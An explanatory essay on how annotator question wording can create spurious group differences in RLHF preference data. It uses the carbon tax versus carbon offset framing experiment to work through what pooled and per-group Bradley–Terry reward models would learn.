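# How question wording can distort group differences in human preference data for AI

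## What preference data are and how wording enters them

Preference data are records of people's judgments about what a language model has written. Usually, a company pays or asks a person, called an annotator, to read a user's request and two possible answers and mark the better one. Developers collect thousands of these choices and train their models to write more answers like the ones annotators chose. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

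Annotators state their preferences in response to a question, and survey researchers have known for decades that a question's wording can change how people respond. This is a particular problem for AI training when the wording affects some groups more than others. For example, if older annotators react strongly to the word "harmful" in the instructions and younger annotators barely notice it, their choices will differ by age even if both groups hold the same views about the AI's answers. A model trained on those choices can then reproduce the difference as if it were a difference in values.

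### From two answers to a trained model

Before annotators compare its answers, a language model has already learned to continue text from a very large body of writing and has trained on examples of good answers. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain why developers also collect these comparisons. Qualities such as tone, politeness or harmlessness have no single correct answer to imitate, and people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

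Their running example comes from PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries gave feedback on answers from 21 language models. One participant asked who the South African president was. An older model, Flan-T5-XXL, answered "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change. The participant preferred GPT-4's answer. Training uses only the request, the two answers and a label for the preferred one.

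Developers then fit a reward model to many such records. They often take a language model and replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, which serves as a score for one answer to a request. Training adjusts the scores until they predict, as well as possible, which answers annotators preferred. If several annotators judged the same pair, developers may first merge their verdicts, for instance by majority vote. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) treats this merging as a design decision in its own right, since it determines whether disagreement is preserved in the training data. Afterwards, the language model being trained generates answers to many requests, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the language model close to its earlier version.

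Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, trains the language model directly on the recorded choices, without a separate reward model. It makes the same statistical assumption as the reward-model approach, so it does not correct for a badly worded question.

That assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write r(A) and r(B) for the rewards of two answers to the same request. Then

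P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

or, put another way, the log-odds of choosing A equal r(A) − r(B). If 70 annotators out of 100 choose A, the odds are 70 to 30, and the reward difference that fits best is ln(70/30), about 0.85. Only the difference matters: scores of 0.85 and 0 fit exactly as well as scores of 5.85 and 5. Now suppose that the same 100 people had answered a slightly different question, and 80 of them had chosen A. The fitted difference would be ln(80/20), about 1.39. The answers are the same and so are the people, yet A's lead has grown by more than half.

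The last stage of training can enlarge such a change. In the idealised solution that Liu and colleagues derive, training multiplies the language model's earlier odds of producing A instead of B by exp([r(A) − r(B)]/τ), where τ sets the strength of the penalty for drifting. With τ at 0.5, a 70–30 split in favour of A multiplies the odds by about 5.4, and an 80–20 split multiplies them by 16. Real training only approximates this solution, but when the penalty is weak, a modest shift in annotators' answers can still change the model's output substantially.

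The formula contains one reward for each answer and no term for who was judging. Liu and colleagues note that this amounts to assuming that all annotators share one preference mechanism. A pooled reward model is a single model that developers fit to everyone's choices, without regard to group or wording.

### Human preferences in current training

Human comparisons are now one of several sources of reward. For mathematics and code, developers can often run tests or compare a result with a known solution instead of asking a person to judge each answer. For open-ended tasks, they increasingly use rubrics, which *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes as lists of explicit criteria that another language model assesses and combines into a score. Developers can also use a model instead of a human annotator to choose between two answers, which is called AI feedback.

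Developers still use human annotators despite these alternatives. *JudgmentBench* (2026) describes rubrics and preferences as the two dominant forms of supervision where answers can't be checked automatically. The chip maker NVIDIA describes its training in unusual detail in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026). Its engineers applied checkable rewards and RLHF in the same training stage, then built several specialist models and distilled them into one. They trained the chat specialist mainly by RLHF, on a mixture that included newly collected preference data. This specialist supplied the training signal for 20% of the prompts in the first round of distillation and 30% in the second. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, also engages crowd workers for "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1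 and Mythos 5.1.

Developers also reuse old judgments. The RLHF data in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) include HelpSteer3, a human-annotated set from 2025, and votes from the public Arena website, where visitors compare chatbots. *Rufus-Air* (2026) collected no new human labels and scored its model's answers with a reward model that others had published. A team that does this inherits whatever the reward model learned from its training data, including any effect of question wording.

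Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that human preferences remain central to safety training, personalisation and evaluation, in response to the objection that they will soon matter less. These areas involve many value judgments, on which people's answers are least settled. Human comparisons make up a shrinking share of training overall, but this is only mildly reassuring because the share has fallen most in areas where wording had the least effect.

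### Where wording can act

A framing effect is a change in judgment caused by describing the same thing, or asking the same question, in different words. For example, people choose differently when they read of a "90% survival rate" than a "10% mortality rate", although the information is identical. Ghafouri and colleagues take this classic medical example from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman.

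The wording that affects annotators' responses can be in the question, in the answer scale and layout, or in the answers being compared. The annotation instrument is everything an annotator sees apart from the item itself.

An annotator asked which of two replies about a dangerous drug dose is "more helpful" may pick the full and exact one, but may pick the refusal when asked which is "less harmful". These answers are consistent because the questions differ, but developers lose that distinction when they label both answers "preferred". Coyne points to a considerable literature in which tiny differences in wording substantially change responses, and sets out several ways to ask about offensive text, such as whether it is offensive, whether most people would find it offensive, or whether the system should be unable to produce it. Each is a reasonable instruction, but each asks the annotator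 to take a different standpoint. According to *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023), workers usually also receive detailed guidance on which styles or values to favour, and developers do not always document or share how they arrived at it.

Answer scales vary just as much. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes HelpSteer3 annotators as giving a number from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows a five-point scale and an eight-point one from early work, and notes that an even number of points rules out a tie. An annotator with no preference can mark the middle of a five-point scale but has to lean one way on an eight-point scale, where a stray cue, such as which answer is on the left, may decide the choice. Developers then often reduce the scale to a chosen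 and a rejected answer, which gives reluctant and firm choices the same weight.

The reward model's input includes the text of the answers, so the model can learn effects of their wording. If annotators favour the survival phrasing over the mortality phrasing, the reward model can learn to score the survival phrasing higher, and developers can check for this by scoring both versions of a sentence. They cannot do the same for the question put to annotators or the rating scale, because the usual reward model takes in only a request and an answer. Any effect of the question or the layout can therefore appear only in the scores of the answers.

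*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that influences people's choices but is missing from the model's input. Ordinary preference learning averages over hidden context in the same way as an election rule called the Borda count. Roughly, an answer scores high if it beats a large share of the alternatives, averaged over all the hidden contexts, and how strongly people feel gets little weight. In one of the paper's examples, a minority of low-income students care a great deal about hearing of Pell Grants, a form of US federal student aid, and the learned scores give their interest too little weight. The hidden context in that example is who is asking, but the wording of the annotator's question fits the definition equally well.

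One newer design partly avoids this. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a generative reward model, a language model that reasons about two answers before scoring them. It can take written principles as an extra input and judge by them; without them, it judges general helpfulness and quality. A developer could in principle give it the criterion that annotators saw, but it would still lack the scale, the layout and the order. Generative reward models also still rely on human choices. The one in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) was trained partly on HelpSteer3 and Arena votes.

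### Uniform and group-dependent effects

A wording effect is uniform if it shifts every group's answers equally, and group-dependent if its size or direction differs between groups. The two kinds of effect distort preference data in different ways. In an invented example, two groups of equal size choose between answers A and B, first under one wording and then under another.

| Wording | Group 1 choosing A | Group 2 choosing A | Gap between groups | Pooled reward difference, r(A) − r(B) |
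|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60% | 60% | none | 0.41 |
| New, uniform effect | 40% | 40% | none | −0.41 |
| New, group-dependent effect | 60% | 40% | 20 points | 0 |

In this example, the uniform effect harms the pooled model more because it reverses the ranking of the two answers, but it doesn't create a false difference between the groups. The group-dependent effect moves the pooled score less but produces a 20-point disagreement between the groups where there was none. Someone who collected data only under the new wording would conclude that the groups want different things, and might build a separate model for each.

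Whether an effect is uniform can depend on the scale of measurement. A move from 50% to 60% and a move from 80% to 90% are both ten points, but in log-odds, the unit of the Bradley–Terry model, the second is twice as large (0.81 against 0.41). When groups start from different levels, a wording that shifts each group by the same number of percentage points can still widen the gap between their rewards.

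A common way to model differences between annotators, which Liu and colleagues review, is to multiply the reward difference by a number representing the annotator's reliability. If that number is positive, it can move a group's choices towards or away from 50–50, but it cannot change which answer the group favours. The correction therefore cannot represent the effect of a wording that takes a group from 60% for A to 40% for A. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that richer models could capture more of the structure, but they object that the causes of unstable answers call for different remedies, and a single noise term would not distinguish between those causes.

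Some annotators answer without having an opinion. Survey researchers call these answers non-attitudes. The term goes back to the political scientist Philip Converse, who in 1964 found only weak correlations between people's answers to the same political questions at different times. A group that has thought less about a topic would presumably give more of these answers and be more easily swayed by wording.

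Others form a view only while answering. They build this view, called a constructed preference, from whatever considerations the question brings to mind, and the same word may bring different considerations to mind in different groups. These answers still carry some information, since someone who picks A in three contexts out of four has a weak preference for A. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on such a preference can be defensible.

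Some people have firm views but read the question differently. Measurement invariance means that people with the same underlying view give the same answers whatever group they belong to. It fails if "helpful" means informative to one group and emotionally supportive to another. Asking everyone twice will not reveal this failure, because each annotator may interpret the word the same way both times.

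These distinctions matter for pluralistic alignment, the effort to build AI systems that represent or serve people with differing values instead of one averaged view. Researchers in this field treat disagreement among annotators as information worth keeping, which is sensible if the annotators disagree about values. If they only read the question differently, the solution is to reword the question, since training a separate model for each group would preserve the misunderstanding.

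Question wording can distort a trained model along group lines only if a change of wording affects annotators' answers differently in different groups, the reward model learns that difference, and the language model trained against the reward model learns it too. Any of these steps could fail. Annotators may ignore the wording, groups may react alike, or a small difference may have little effect amid the rest of the training data. No known study has randomised the wording, compared groups and trained a reward model on the result, so the evidence for each step has to come from different experiments.

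## The carbon tax and carbon offset experiment

Changing one word in the description of a carbon charge produced a wide gap between Democrats' and Republicans' choices. In *A Dirty Word or a Dirty World?*, Hardisty, Johnson and Weber (2010) asked Americans to choose between two identical products, one of which cost slightly more because its price included a charge for carbon dioxide emissions. Some participants saw the charge described as a "carbon tax" and others as a "carbon offset". Democrats chose much the same way under both labels, but Republicans picked the more expensive product far less often when the charge was called a tax.

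The task has the same form as most preference data. No AI was involved, so the experiment is evidence only about whether wording can affect groups differently. The label appeared both in the explanation that participants read first and in the description of the more expensive product, so it was partly a feature of the instrument and partly of the item.

### The choices under each label

The researchers recruited 275 people for Study 1 through online advertisements. They dropped five who had rushed and 25 who contradicted themselves by choosing one product and then rating the other as preferable. Of the remaining 245, 38% called themselves Democrats, 25% Republicans and 37% "none of the above", whom the researchers label Independents.

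Participants read a page explaining that the prices of some products would rise to pay for alternative energy or for removing carbon. They then chose one option from each of four pairs, which covered petrol, flights, electricity and computers. In one pair, a return flight from New York to Los Angeles cost $345 without the tax or offset and $352 with it.

In Study 1, the explanations given to the two groups differed by a whole sentence. The tax group read that the aim was to make prices reflect "the true cost to society", and the offset group read that it was to make an activity "carbon neutral". This was a flaw because people may have been responding to the rationale instead of the label. In Study 2, 337 people chose between two airline tickets, and the explanations differed only in whether they used the word "tax" or "offset".

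| Share choosing the costlier product | Offset | Tax | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, Democrats | 56% | 50% | 6 points |
| Study 1, Independents | 49% | 28% | 21 points |
| Study 1, Republicans | 53% | 13% | 40 points |
| Study 2, Democrats | 64% | 62% | 2 points |
| Study 2, Independents | 63% | 37% | 26 points |
| Study 2, Republicans | 58% | 26% | 32 points |

The pattern held after the correction. In Study 2, Democrats and Republicans were 6 points apart under "offset" and 36 points apart under "tax", so the wording clearly had a group-dependent effect. Neither word is a neutral baseline, and no group saw the charge without a label, so it is unclear whether "tax" put Republicans off or "offset" won them over.

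The exact effect sizes are uncertain. Study 1 had about 60 Republicans, so if they were split evenly between the two labels, the 13% figure comes from about 30 people making four choices each. But the same interaction between label and party appeared in both studies, and in Study 1 it remained when the researchers adjusted for general attitudes to the environment, which they measured in 157 participants.

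### Query theory

Hardisty, Johnson and Weber explain the result with query theory, according to which people construct a preference while deciding by querying their memory one question at a time. Columbia Business School gives the example of choosing between a $40 gift card today and a $45 one in a week. Someone's first thought might be of a book they want to read now, or that they need nothing at the moment and could use the extra $5.

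The order matters because recalling one set of reasons makes it harder to recall the next, an effect called output interference, so the first question tends to bring up more reasons than the second. The theory was first applied to the endowment effect, the tendency of people selling an object to demand at least twice what others would give up to get it. In *Aspects of Endowment*, Johnson, Häubl and Keinan (2007) eliminated this gap just by changing the order of the questions.

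In the carbon experiment, the label would change how appealing the costlier ticket sounds. People would first think of reasons to choose whichever ticket sounds better, and those reasons would make it harder to think of reasons for the other. Someone who dislikes the word "tax" would start with reasons to buy the cheaper ticket and come up with few against it. Someone who doesn't mind the word would start with the environmental benefit under either label.

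To test this, the researchers had Study 2 participants type their thoughts one at a time before choosing. Afterwards participants marked each thought as favouring the costlier ticket, the cheaper one or neither. The researchers scored the order of these thoughts as

2 × (median position of thoughts for the cheaper ticket − median position of thoughts for the costlier ticket) / number of thoughts

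Suppose someone lists four thoughts, the first two favoring the more expensive ticket and the last two favoring the cheaper one. The median positions are 1.5 and 3.5, so the score is 2 × (3.5 − 1.5)/4 = 1, the maximum. The reverse order scores −1.

Under the "tax" label, scores fell from Democrats to Independents to Republicans, meaning that thoughts favouring the cheaper ticket came earliest for Republicans and latest for Democrats. Under "offset", the scores showed no significant trend. People who thought of supporting reasons earlier also tended to think of more of them. The order and balance of people's thoughts together accounted for about half of the variation in their choices.

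The researchers then used a mediation analysis to test how much of the party difference under "tax" was explained by these thoughts. Adjusting for the thoughts' order and balance reduced the party coefficient from 0.82 to 0.59. Coefficients from separate logistic regressions are not strictly comparable, but this result suggests that the recorded thoughts explain part of the difference and leave most of it unexplained. That is perhaps unsurprising, since participants listed only 2.7 thoughts on average. The researchers also considered whether "tax" simply put Republicans in a bad mood. Mood did not differ significantly between the labels, although participants reported it only after choosing.

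People may also have listed thoughts to justify a ticket they already favoured. In Study 3, the researchers therefore told 316 participants which reasons to list first. Half had to start with reasons for the ticket carrying the charge, and half with reasons for the cheaper one. Based on Study 2, the researchers considered the first order natural for everyone except Republicans facing a tax, and the reverse natural for that group. The party trend under "tax" reappeared when people followed their natural order (p = .05), but neither label produced a significant trend when they followed the unnatural one.

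The researchers conclude that the order of thoughts helped cause the framing effect, but the result is fragile. Only 46% of Republicans in the unnatural-order tax condition followed the instruction; many instead started with arguments against the tax. The main analysis excludes people who did not comply. If a quarter of the participants were Republicans, as in Study 1, that condition had about 20 of them and the analysis kept about nine, quite possibly those who minded taxes least. With non-compliers included, the natural-order trend under "tax" weakened to p = .06 on a one-tailed test, which the researchers call significant although it misses the usual 5% threshold.

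The grouping also complicates the comparison, because in the natural-order tax condition Republicans began with the cheaper ticket and Democrats with the taxed one. If order affects choices, these groups would choose differently even if they felt the same about taxes. Study 3 is therefore some evidence that order matters, but little further evidence that party does.

A later meta-analysis of 27 papers supports the general mechanism better. Across 11,202 people, framing shifted the order of thoughts by about a third of a standard deviation, and instructing people to think in a different order reduced framing's effect on choices. Here too, thoughts accounted for only part of the effect.

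### Whether a tax and an offset are the same thing

Calling this a framing effect assumes that both labels describe the same thing. In Study 2 the flight, the prices and the stated use of the money were identical. But in ordinary English, a tax is a compulsory payment to a government, while an offset is usually a voluntary payment towards cutting emissions somewhere else. A Republican who doubts that the government will spend the money as promised could therefore accept the offset and refuse the tax without being inconsistent.

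Hardisty later described the words as giving people different information. "Taxes feel like you're charging people money for nothing," he said in a UBC press release, *How to make carbon pricing more palatable to air travellers*, whereas an offset gives people some idea of where the payment goes.

Support for a carbon tax can depend heavily on what the revenue will fund. The National Surveys on Energy and Environment (2018), a series of US polls by the University of Michigan and Muhlenberg College, found in autumn 2013 that 22% of Americans supported a carbon tax with no stated use for the revenue. When the revenue would fund renewable energy research, 60% supported it, including 55% of Republicans. By 2016 the gain had shrunk from 38 points to 16. Many people were evidently willing to accept a policy openly called a tax once they knew what it would fund. But Hardisty, Johnson and Weber told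 both of their groups how the money would be used, so missing information can't explain their result unless some participants disbelieved what they were told when they saw the word "tax".

Study 1 offers a partial check on the other difference, between compulsory and voluntary payments, because participants also rated whether the charge should be mandatory for all products of that type. A mandatory offset is close to a tax in practice, so if people had objected to the tax only because it sounded compulsory, the label should not have affected these ratings. It still did among non-Democrats, although the standardised effect was only 0.4, compared with 1.3 for Independents' choices and 2.0 for Republicans'. The two measures use different scales, but it seems unlikely that people disliked "tax" only because it implied compulsion.

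### Upstream offsets and downstream taxes

Hardisty, Beall and colleagues (2019), in *A carbon price by another name may seem sweeter*, again used airline tickets, and varied both the name of the charge and who faced it. *Study*, by co-author Romero-Canyas (2019), describes an experiment with 588 Americans in six groups. Four groups read about a policy that charged either fuel producers and importers ("upstream") or consumers ("downstream"), with the charge called either an offset or a tax. The other two groups read no explanation, and one of them also saw no fee. Everyone saw five pairs of similarly priced flights and chose one flight from each pair. In the groups that saw a fee, one flight in each pair listed it as a separate $14 line, and that flight's total price was the same as the other's or less than $10 higher.

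Participants chose the flight with the fee about 72% of the time when the fee was described as an upstream offset, and between 54% and 62% of the time in the other fee conditions. They also chose that flight more often with the upstream offset description than with no explanation, which suggests that the description attracted people rather than just not putting them off. In a final experiment, participants said they preferred offsets because they expected them to do more for the environment. They apparently took "tax" and "offset" to describe policies with different results.

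The 2019 results only partly support the 2010 finding. The press release emphasises the contrast between a "carbon offset for aviation fuel production and import" and a "carbon tax for airplane travel", which differ in both label and payer. When consumers were charged, support for the offset and the tax both fell within the 54–62% range, so the label alone made a difference of at most eight points. In Study 2 of the 2010 paper, the corresponding difference was about 18 points across all participants, assuming the same mix of parties as in Study 1. The published summaries of the 2019 work don't include results by party, so we can't tell from them whether Republicans again reacted more strongly to the label. Hardisty and colleagues have made the data public, and a reanalysis could check this if the data include participants' party.

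### What the samples allow

People who answer online advertisements for decision studies are not a random sample of either party. This is a minor problem for comparing the labels, since the groups that saw each one had similar demographics. It is a bigger problem for estimating the size of the party difference, because Republicans who sign up for such studies may react to "tax" more or less strongly than other Republicans.

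The national surveys make it unlikely that the aversion was peculiar to this sample. Republican opponents of a carbon tax outnumbered Republican supporters by 78 points in autumn 2011 and still by 33 points in autumn 2016. Query theory's account of Democrats assumes that they have positive associations with carbon taxes, but Democratic supporters outnumbered opponents in fewer than half of the surveys. Because opinion in both parties moved so much within a few years, a label effect measured before 2010 may be larger or smaller now.

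Nobody in these experiments bought a ticket. Ritchie, Sie and colleagues (2019) note in *Effects of climate change policies on aviation carbon offsetting* that fewer than 10% of air travellers buy voluntary offsets. By contrast, around 60% of Study 2 participants chose the ticket that included an offset. Hardisty, Johnson and Weber expected real purchases to be rarer but thought the label would still affect them. The lack of real purchases may matter less for annotation, since annotators usually don't live with the consequences of their choices either.

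### Replications

The 2010 experiment has no known direct replication. *Are consumption taxes really disliked more than equivalent costs?* (Olsen, Kogler and colleagues, 2019) is the closest independent test. It repeated two American experiments from 2011 on the attraction of avoiding a tax. In one of the original experiments, 76% of participants would drive 30 minutes for a television sold "tax-free, which is equivalent to an 8% discount", compared with 59% for an ordinary 9% discount.

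Olsen and colleagues committed to their methods in advance and used much larger samples. The shares were 66% and 64% in the United States, and 80% and 79% in Britain, where discounts and driving times were adapted to local conditions. The other experiment, which measured how long people would queue for a discount, found a small effect in the United States and no significant effect in Britain. They also tested whether the effect varied with political ideology, party or satisfaction with the government, and found no clear evidence that it did in either country. In the television experiment, one of 21 such tests was significant, for attitudes to paying tax, but about one would be expected by chance.

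These results are evidence against the idea that conservatives react badly to the word "tax" in every context. They do not refute the carbon result, because shoppers in these scenarios were avoiding a tax instead of paying one, and no participant saw the word "offset". Olsen and colleagues also did not repeat the 2011 experiment that had found stronger tax aversion among supporters of anti-tax parties.

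Most attempts to confirm other party-specific framing effects on environmental questions have found little support for them. FORRT's atlas of replication studies lists a failed 2026 replication of *Red, white, and blue enough to be green*, in which appeals based on conservative values did not narrow the gap between liberals and conservatives. In two large replications, Stanley, Klas and colleagues found limited evidence that comparing the environment with its past appeals especially to the political right (*The effects of a temporal framing manipulation on environmentalism*). Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) tested ten messages on 13,544 Americans in *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*. Six shifted several attitudes, but only by one to four percentage points and with little variation between parties.

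Those studies tested persuasive messages, whereas the carbon experiment changed the name of one option. A name may well affect a choice between two tickets more than a paragraph of argument affects a general attitude. Still, 32 points is far larger than the effects those studies found, and a new study would probably find a smaller effect.

Hardisty, Johnson and Weber left open whether conservatives are more sensitive to framing in general, or whether some other word would affect Democrats but not Republicans. *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* reports tentative evidence for the second possibility, from experiments in which people read about crime and suggested a response. When crime was described as a beast, Democrats and Independents were 12% and 13% more likely to recommend tougher enforcement, while Republicans were 3% less likely to. These party differences are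 small and only suggestive, but they run in the opposite direction to the carbon result. Researchers would therefore have to measure each group's sensitivity separately for each wording, since a group that barely reacts to one word may react strongly to another.

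## What a reward model would learn from the carbon choices

If a developer had trained a reward model on the airline-ticket choices from Study 2 of the carbon experiment, the model would have given the more expensive ticket a higher score when annotators read "offset" and the cheaper one a higher score when they read "tax". This is an illustration, since nobody has trained such a model, but it follows arithmetically from the share of each party that chose each ticket in the experiment.

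### Splitting a choice into preference and wording

Let P(g,w) be the share of group g that chooses the costlier ticket under wording w. A simple way to separate what people want from what the wording does to them is

ln[P(g,w) / (1 − P(g,w))] = v(g) + d(g,w)

The group g is Democrats, Independents or Republicans, and the wording w is "offset" or "tax". The group's underlying preference is v(g), the log-odds of choosing the costlier ticket if the wording had no influence. The shift that wording w causes in that group is d(g,w). If a wording makes both tickets more appealing by the same amount, d is zero, because only the difference between the tickets counts. Because the equation is in log-odds, its left-hand side is also the reward difference that a Bradley–Terry model would learn from that group alone.

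The formula assumes that an underlying preference exists and that wording adds to it. If query theory is right and people form their preferences while answering, v(g) may be little more than a convenient baseline.

The calculation also assumes that the label, "tax" or "offset", is part of only the question, so the reward model receives the two tickets without it. The tickets' full descriptions did include the label, and a model that received them could learn separate scores for a taxed ticket and an offset ticket.

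| Reward of the costlier ticket over the cheaper one | "Offset" | "Tax" | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 0.58 | 0.49 | −0.09 |
| Independents | 0.53 | −0.53 | −1.06 |
| Republicans | 0.32 | −1.05 | −1.37 |
| Equal numbers from each party | 0.48 | −0.34 | −0.81 |

(The changes come from unrounded figures.)

### The pooled reward

In a sample with equal numbers from each party, 61.7% choose the costlier ticket when the charge is called an "offset" and 41.7% when it is called a "tax". The fitted rewards for that ticket are ln(0.617/0.383), about 0.48, and ln(0.417/0.583), about −0.34, so the reward model ranks it above the other ticket under "offset" and below it under "tax". If the drift penalty τ is 0.5, the next stage of training would multiply the odds of recommending the costlier ticket by about 2.6 under "offset" and roughly halve them under "tax".

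*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) describes a reward model fitted to mixed users as representing a "mythical user". When the label is "tax", this user picks the costlier ticket 42% of the time, a rate that matches none of the three parties. Pooling also spreads the wording effect to people who barely showed it. Democrats' log-odds fell by 0.09 when the label changed, but the pooled reward, which would steer the model for everyone, fell by 0.81.

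Merging annotators' verdicts before training increases the effect of the wording. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that many prominent systems first reduce disagreement to a majority vote. If one annotator from each party judges each pair and the developer keeps only the majority verdict, the costlier ticket wins 67% of the time under "offset" and 37% under "tax", and the distance between the two fitted rewards grows from 0.81 to 1.26.

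The finished model would probably show little sign of the disagreement. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (*Diverging Preferences*, 2024) trained reward models on MultiPref, a dataset in which four annotators judged each pair of answers. A model trained on majority labels gave its favoured answer an average 79% chance of winning where annotators agreed, and 80% where they disagreed. Training on every annotator's label instead lowered these figures to 67% and 66%. The model was less confident overall, but still about as confident where annotators disagreed as where they agreed.

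### Changing who is in the pool

In a pool made up only of Democrats and Republicans, let q be the fraction who are Democrats. The share choosing the costlier ticket under "tax" is

0.62q + 0.26(1 − q) = 0.26 + 0.36q

This share reaches one half when q is two thirds. A reward model would learn a small positive reward from a pool that was 70% Democratic and a small negative one from a pool that was 60% Democratic. Under "offset" the share is 0.58 + 0.06q, which is above one half for any mix.

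Independents make the condition stricter because most of them also rejected the tax. If a third of the pool is independents, at least 56% has to be Democrats, and only about 10% can be Republicans.

The two-thirds threshold is imprecise. If Republicans were a quarter of the participants, as in Study 1, only about 42 of them saw the "tax" label in Study 2. Moving their choice share up or down by one standard error, about seven percentage points, puts the threshold anywhere from 59% to 72%. The difference between the labels is more certain. A developer who wrote "offset" would have got the same ranking whatever the annotators' politics, but with "tax" the ranking would have depended on who was recruited.

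### Why more data does not help

Collecting more choices under the same wording makes the estimate more precise without moving it towards v. With annotators divided equally among the parties, the estimated pooled reward under "tax" centres on −0.34 whether there are 300 annotators or 30,000. The larger sample only reduces the 95% margin of error, from about ±0.23 to about ±0.02.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that Bradley–Terry training converges on the closest fit to the choice shares in the data, however those choices came about. According to *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), combining many judgments can deal with random noise, but framing produces structured errors that methods designed for random noise don't remove.

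More data can't separate preference from wording either. Republicans' log-odds under "tax" were −1.05. They may have disliked the costlier ticket that much, with the word having no effect (v = −1.05, d = 0), or they may have mildly liked it but been put off by the word (v = 0.32, d = −1.37). Any other pair of numbers that adds up to −1.05 fits equally well, no matter how many Republicans are surveyed.

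A second wording helps only partly. Subtracting one condition from the other removes v:

[v(g) + d(g,tax)] − [v(g) + d(g,offset)] = d(g,tax) − d(g,offset)

The result is −1.37 for Republicans and −0.09 for Democrats. This shows that the effect of wording depends on the group, whatever the parties' underlying preferences. But those preferences remain unknown, because adding any number to v(g) and subtracting it from both shifts leaves every prediction unchanged. The underlying gap between Democrats and Republicans is 0.25 if "offset" is the neutral word and 1.54 if "tax" is. Averaging the two conditions gives 0.89, but this assumes that the two words shift each party's choices by equal amounts in opposite directions. A third wording would not determine the gap, because it would add one unknown shift as well as one measurement for each group.

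Test designers have the same difficulty. One group may do worse on an exam question because its members know less or because something in the question confuses them. *Differential Item Functioning* (Wallin and Huang, 2026) shows that an analyst can raise a group's assumed ability, adjust every question's difficulty for that group to compensate, and predict exactly the same answers. The usual remedy is an anchor, a question that the analyst assumes works the same way in every group.

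A bad anchor can make fair questions look biased. In Wallin and Huang's example, three of five questions treat two groups alike, while the fourth and fifth are easier for one group by 0.6 and 0.8 in log-odds. An analyst who picks the fifth question as the anchor will overestimate this group's average ability by 0.8 and conclude that the three fair questions are biased against it. The data fit this wrong account as well as the true one. Calling "offset" the neutral label means choosing an anchor, and the choices in Study 2 can't confirm that it is a good one.

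The word may also have changed how much people thought about the ticket's benefits. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models the log-odds of a choice as a default tendency plus attention multiplied by the true reward difference. Republicans who saw "tax" may have felt an added dislike, which would shift the default, or they may have stopped weighing what the money would pay for, which would reduce attention. Xing proves that choices alone cannot separate defaults, attention and rewards, because for any rewards an analyst proposes, some set of defaults reproduces the data exactly.

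Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a general form of this problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They showed that different combinations of what someone wants and how they decide can explain the same behaviour, and that favouring simpler explanations does not identify the right one. A developer therefore has to add a normative assumption from outside the data. They might argue that "tax" describes a particular charge more accurately. Another option is to estimate preferences only from people who choose consistently across wordings, as Goldin and Reck (2020) do in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*.

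### Asking the same person twice

Developers can resolve some ambiguities by collecting richer answers than a single forced choice. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, point out that a 50–50 split among anonymous annotators could mean that everyone is guessing, that the two halves hold firm, opposite views, or that nobody has a preference and the form forced them to pick. Developers can detect firm disagreement by asking the same people again, since annotators with firm views repeat their answers, and can detect indifference by letting people decline to choose.

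Neither addition removes a stable wording effect, since a Republican put off by the word "tax" would probably be put off both times. Saravanan and colleagues score choices as +1 and −1 and define persistent disagreement as the variance between people's average scores. In a pool split equally between Democrats and Republicans, the part of this variance due to party is 0.004 with "offset" and 0.13 with "tax". Under their decision rule, developers should personalise when persistent disagreement is high and few people lack a preference. A developer who follows this rule could therefore move towards building separate models just because the question used the word "tax".

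### A separate reward model for each party

Each of those models would learn v(g) + d(g,w) for its own party, including that party's full shift. Under "tax", the Democratic model would give the costlier ticket a reward of 0.49 and the Republican model −1.05, a gap of 1.54. Under "offset", the gap would be only 0.25. The 1.54 gap has a standard error of about 0.4, again assuming the party mix of Study 1.

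Separate models would be worse than pooling for Republicans. The pooled reward fell by 0.81 when the label changed from "offset" to "tax", but the Republican model's reward would fall by 1.37. At τ = 0.5, training against the Republican model would nearly double the odds of recommending the costlier ticket under "offset" and cut them to about an eighth under "tax". Democrats would do better with their own model, since its reward would barely change. Separate models would therefore give the full distortion to the group whose choices depend on the wording, and the result would look like respect for that group's values.

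### When the wording varies and nobody records it

A dataset can also combine batches that annotators judged under different instructions. If half the ticket choices were made under each label and the developer kept no record of which, the pooled share would be 51.7% and the reward 0.07. The pooled result would look like indifference between the tickets, although the result under either label alone would not.

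The mixture can also create or hide a party gap. Suppose one contractor recruits mostly Democrats and another mostly Republicans, and each writes its own instructions. If the Democrats read "offset" and the Republicans read "tax", the apparent gap is 1.62. If the instructions are swapped, the gap falls to 0.17.

Unrecorded wording is a form of hidden context, *Distributional Preference Learning*'s term for influences missing from the reward model's input. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) also counts the annotators' rubric as hidden context. *Distributional Preference Learning* proves that, with unlimited data and no restriction on the scores, Bradley–Terry training ranks answers by their Borda count, meaning their average probability of beating the other answers. With only two answers, this ranks the majority choice first, but with three or more, the top-ranked answer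 may not be the one a majority prefers.

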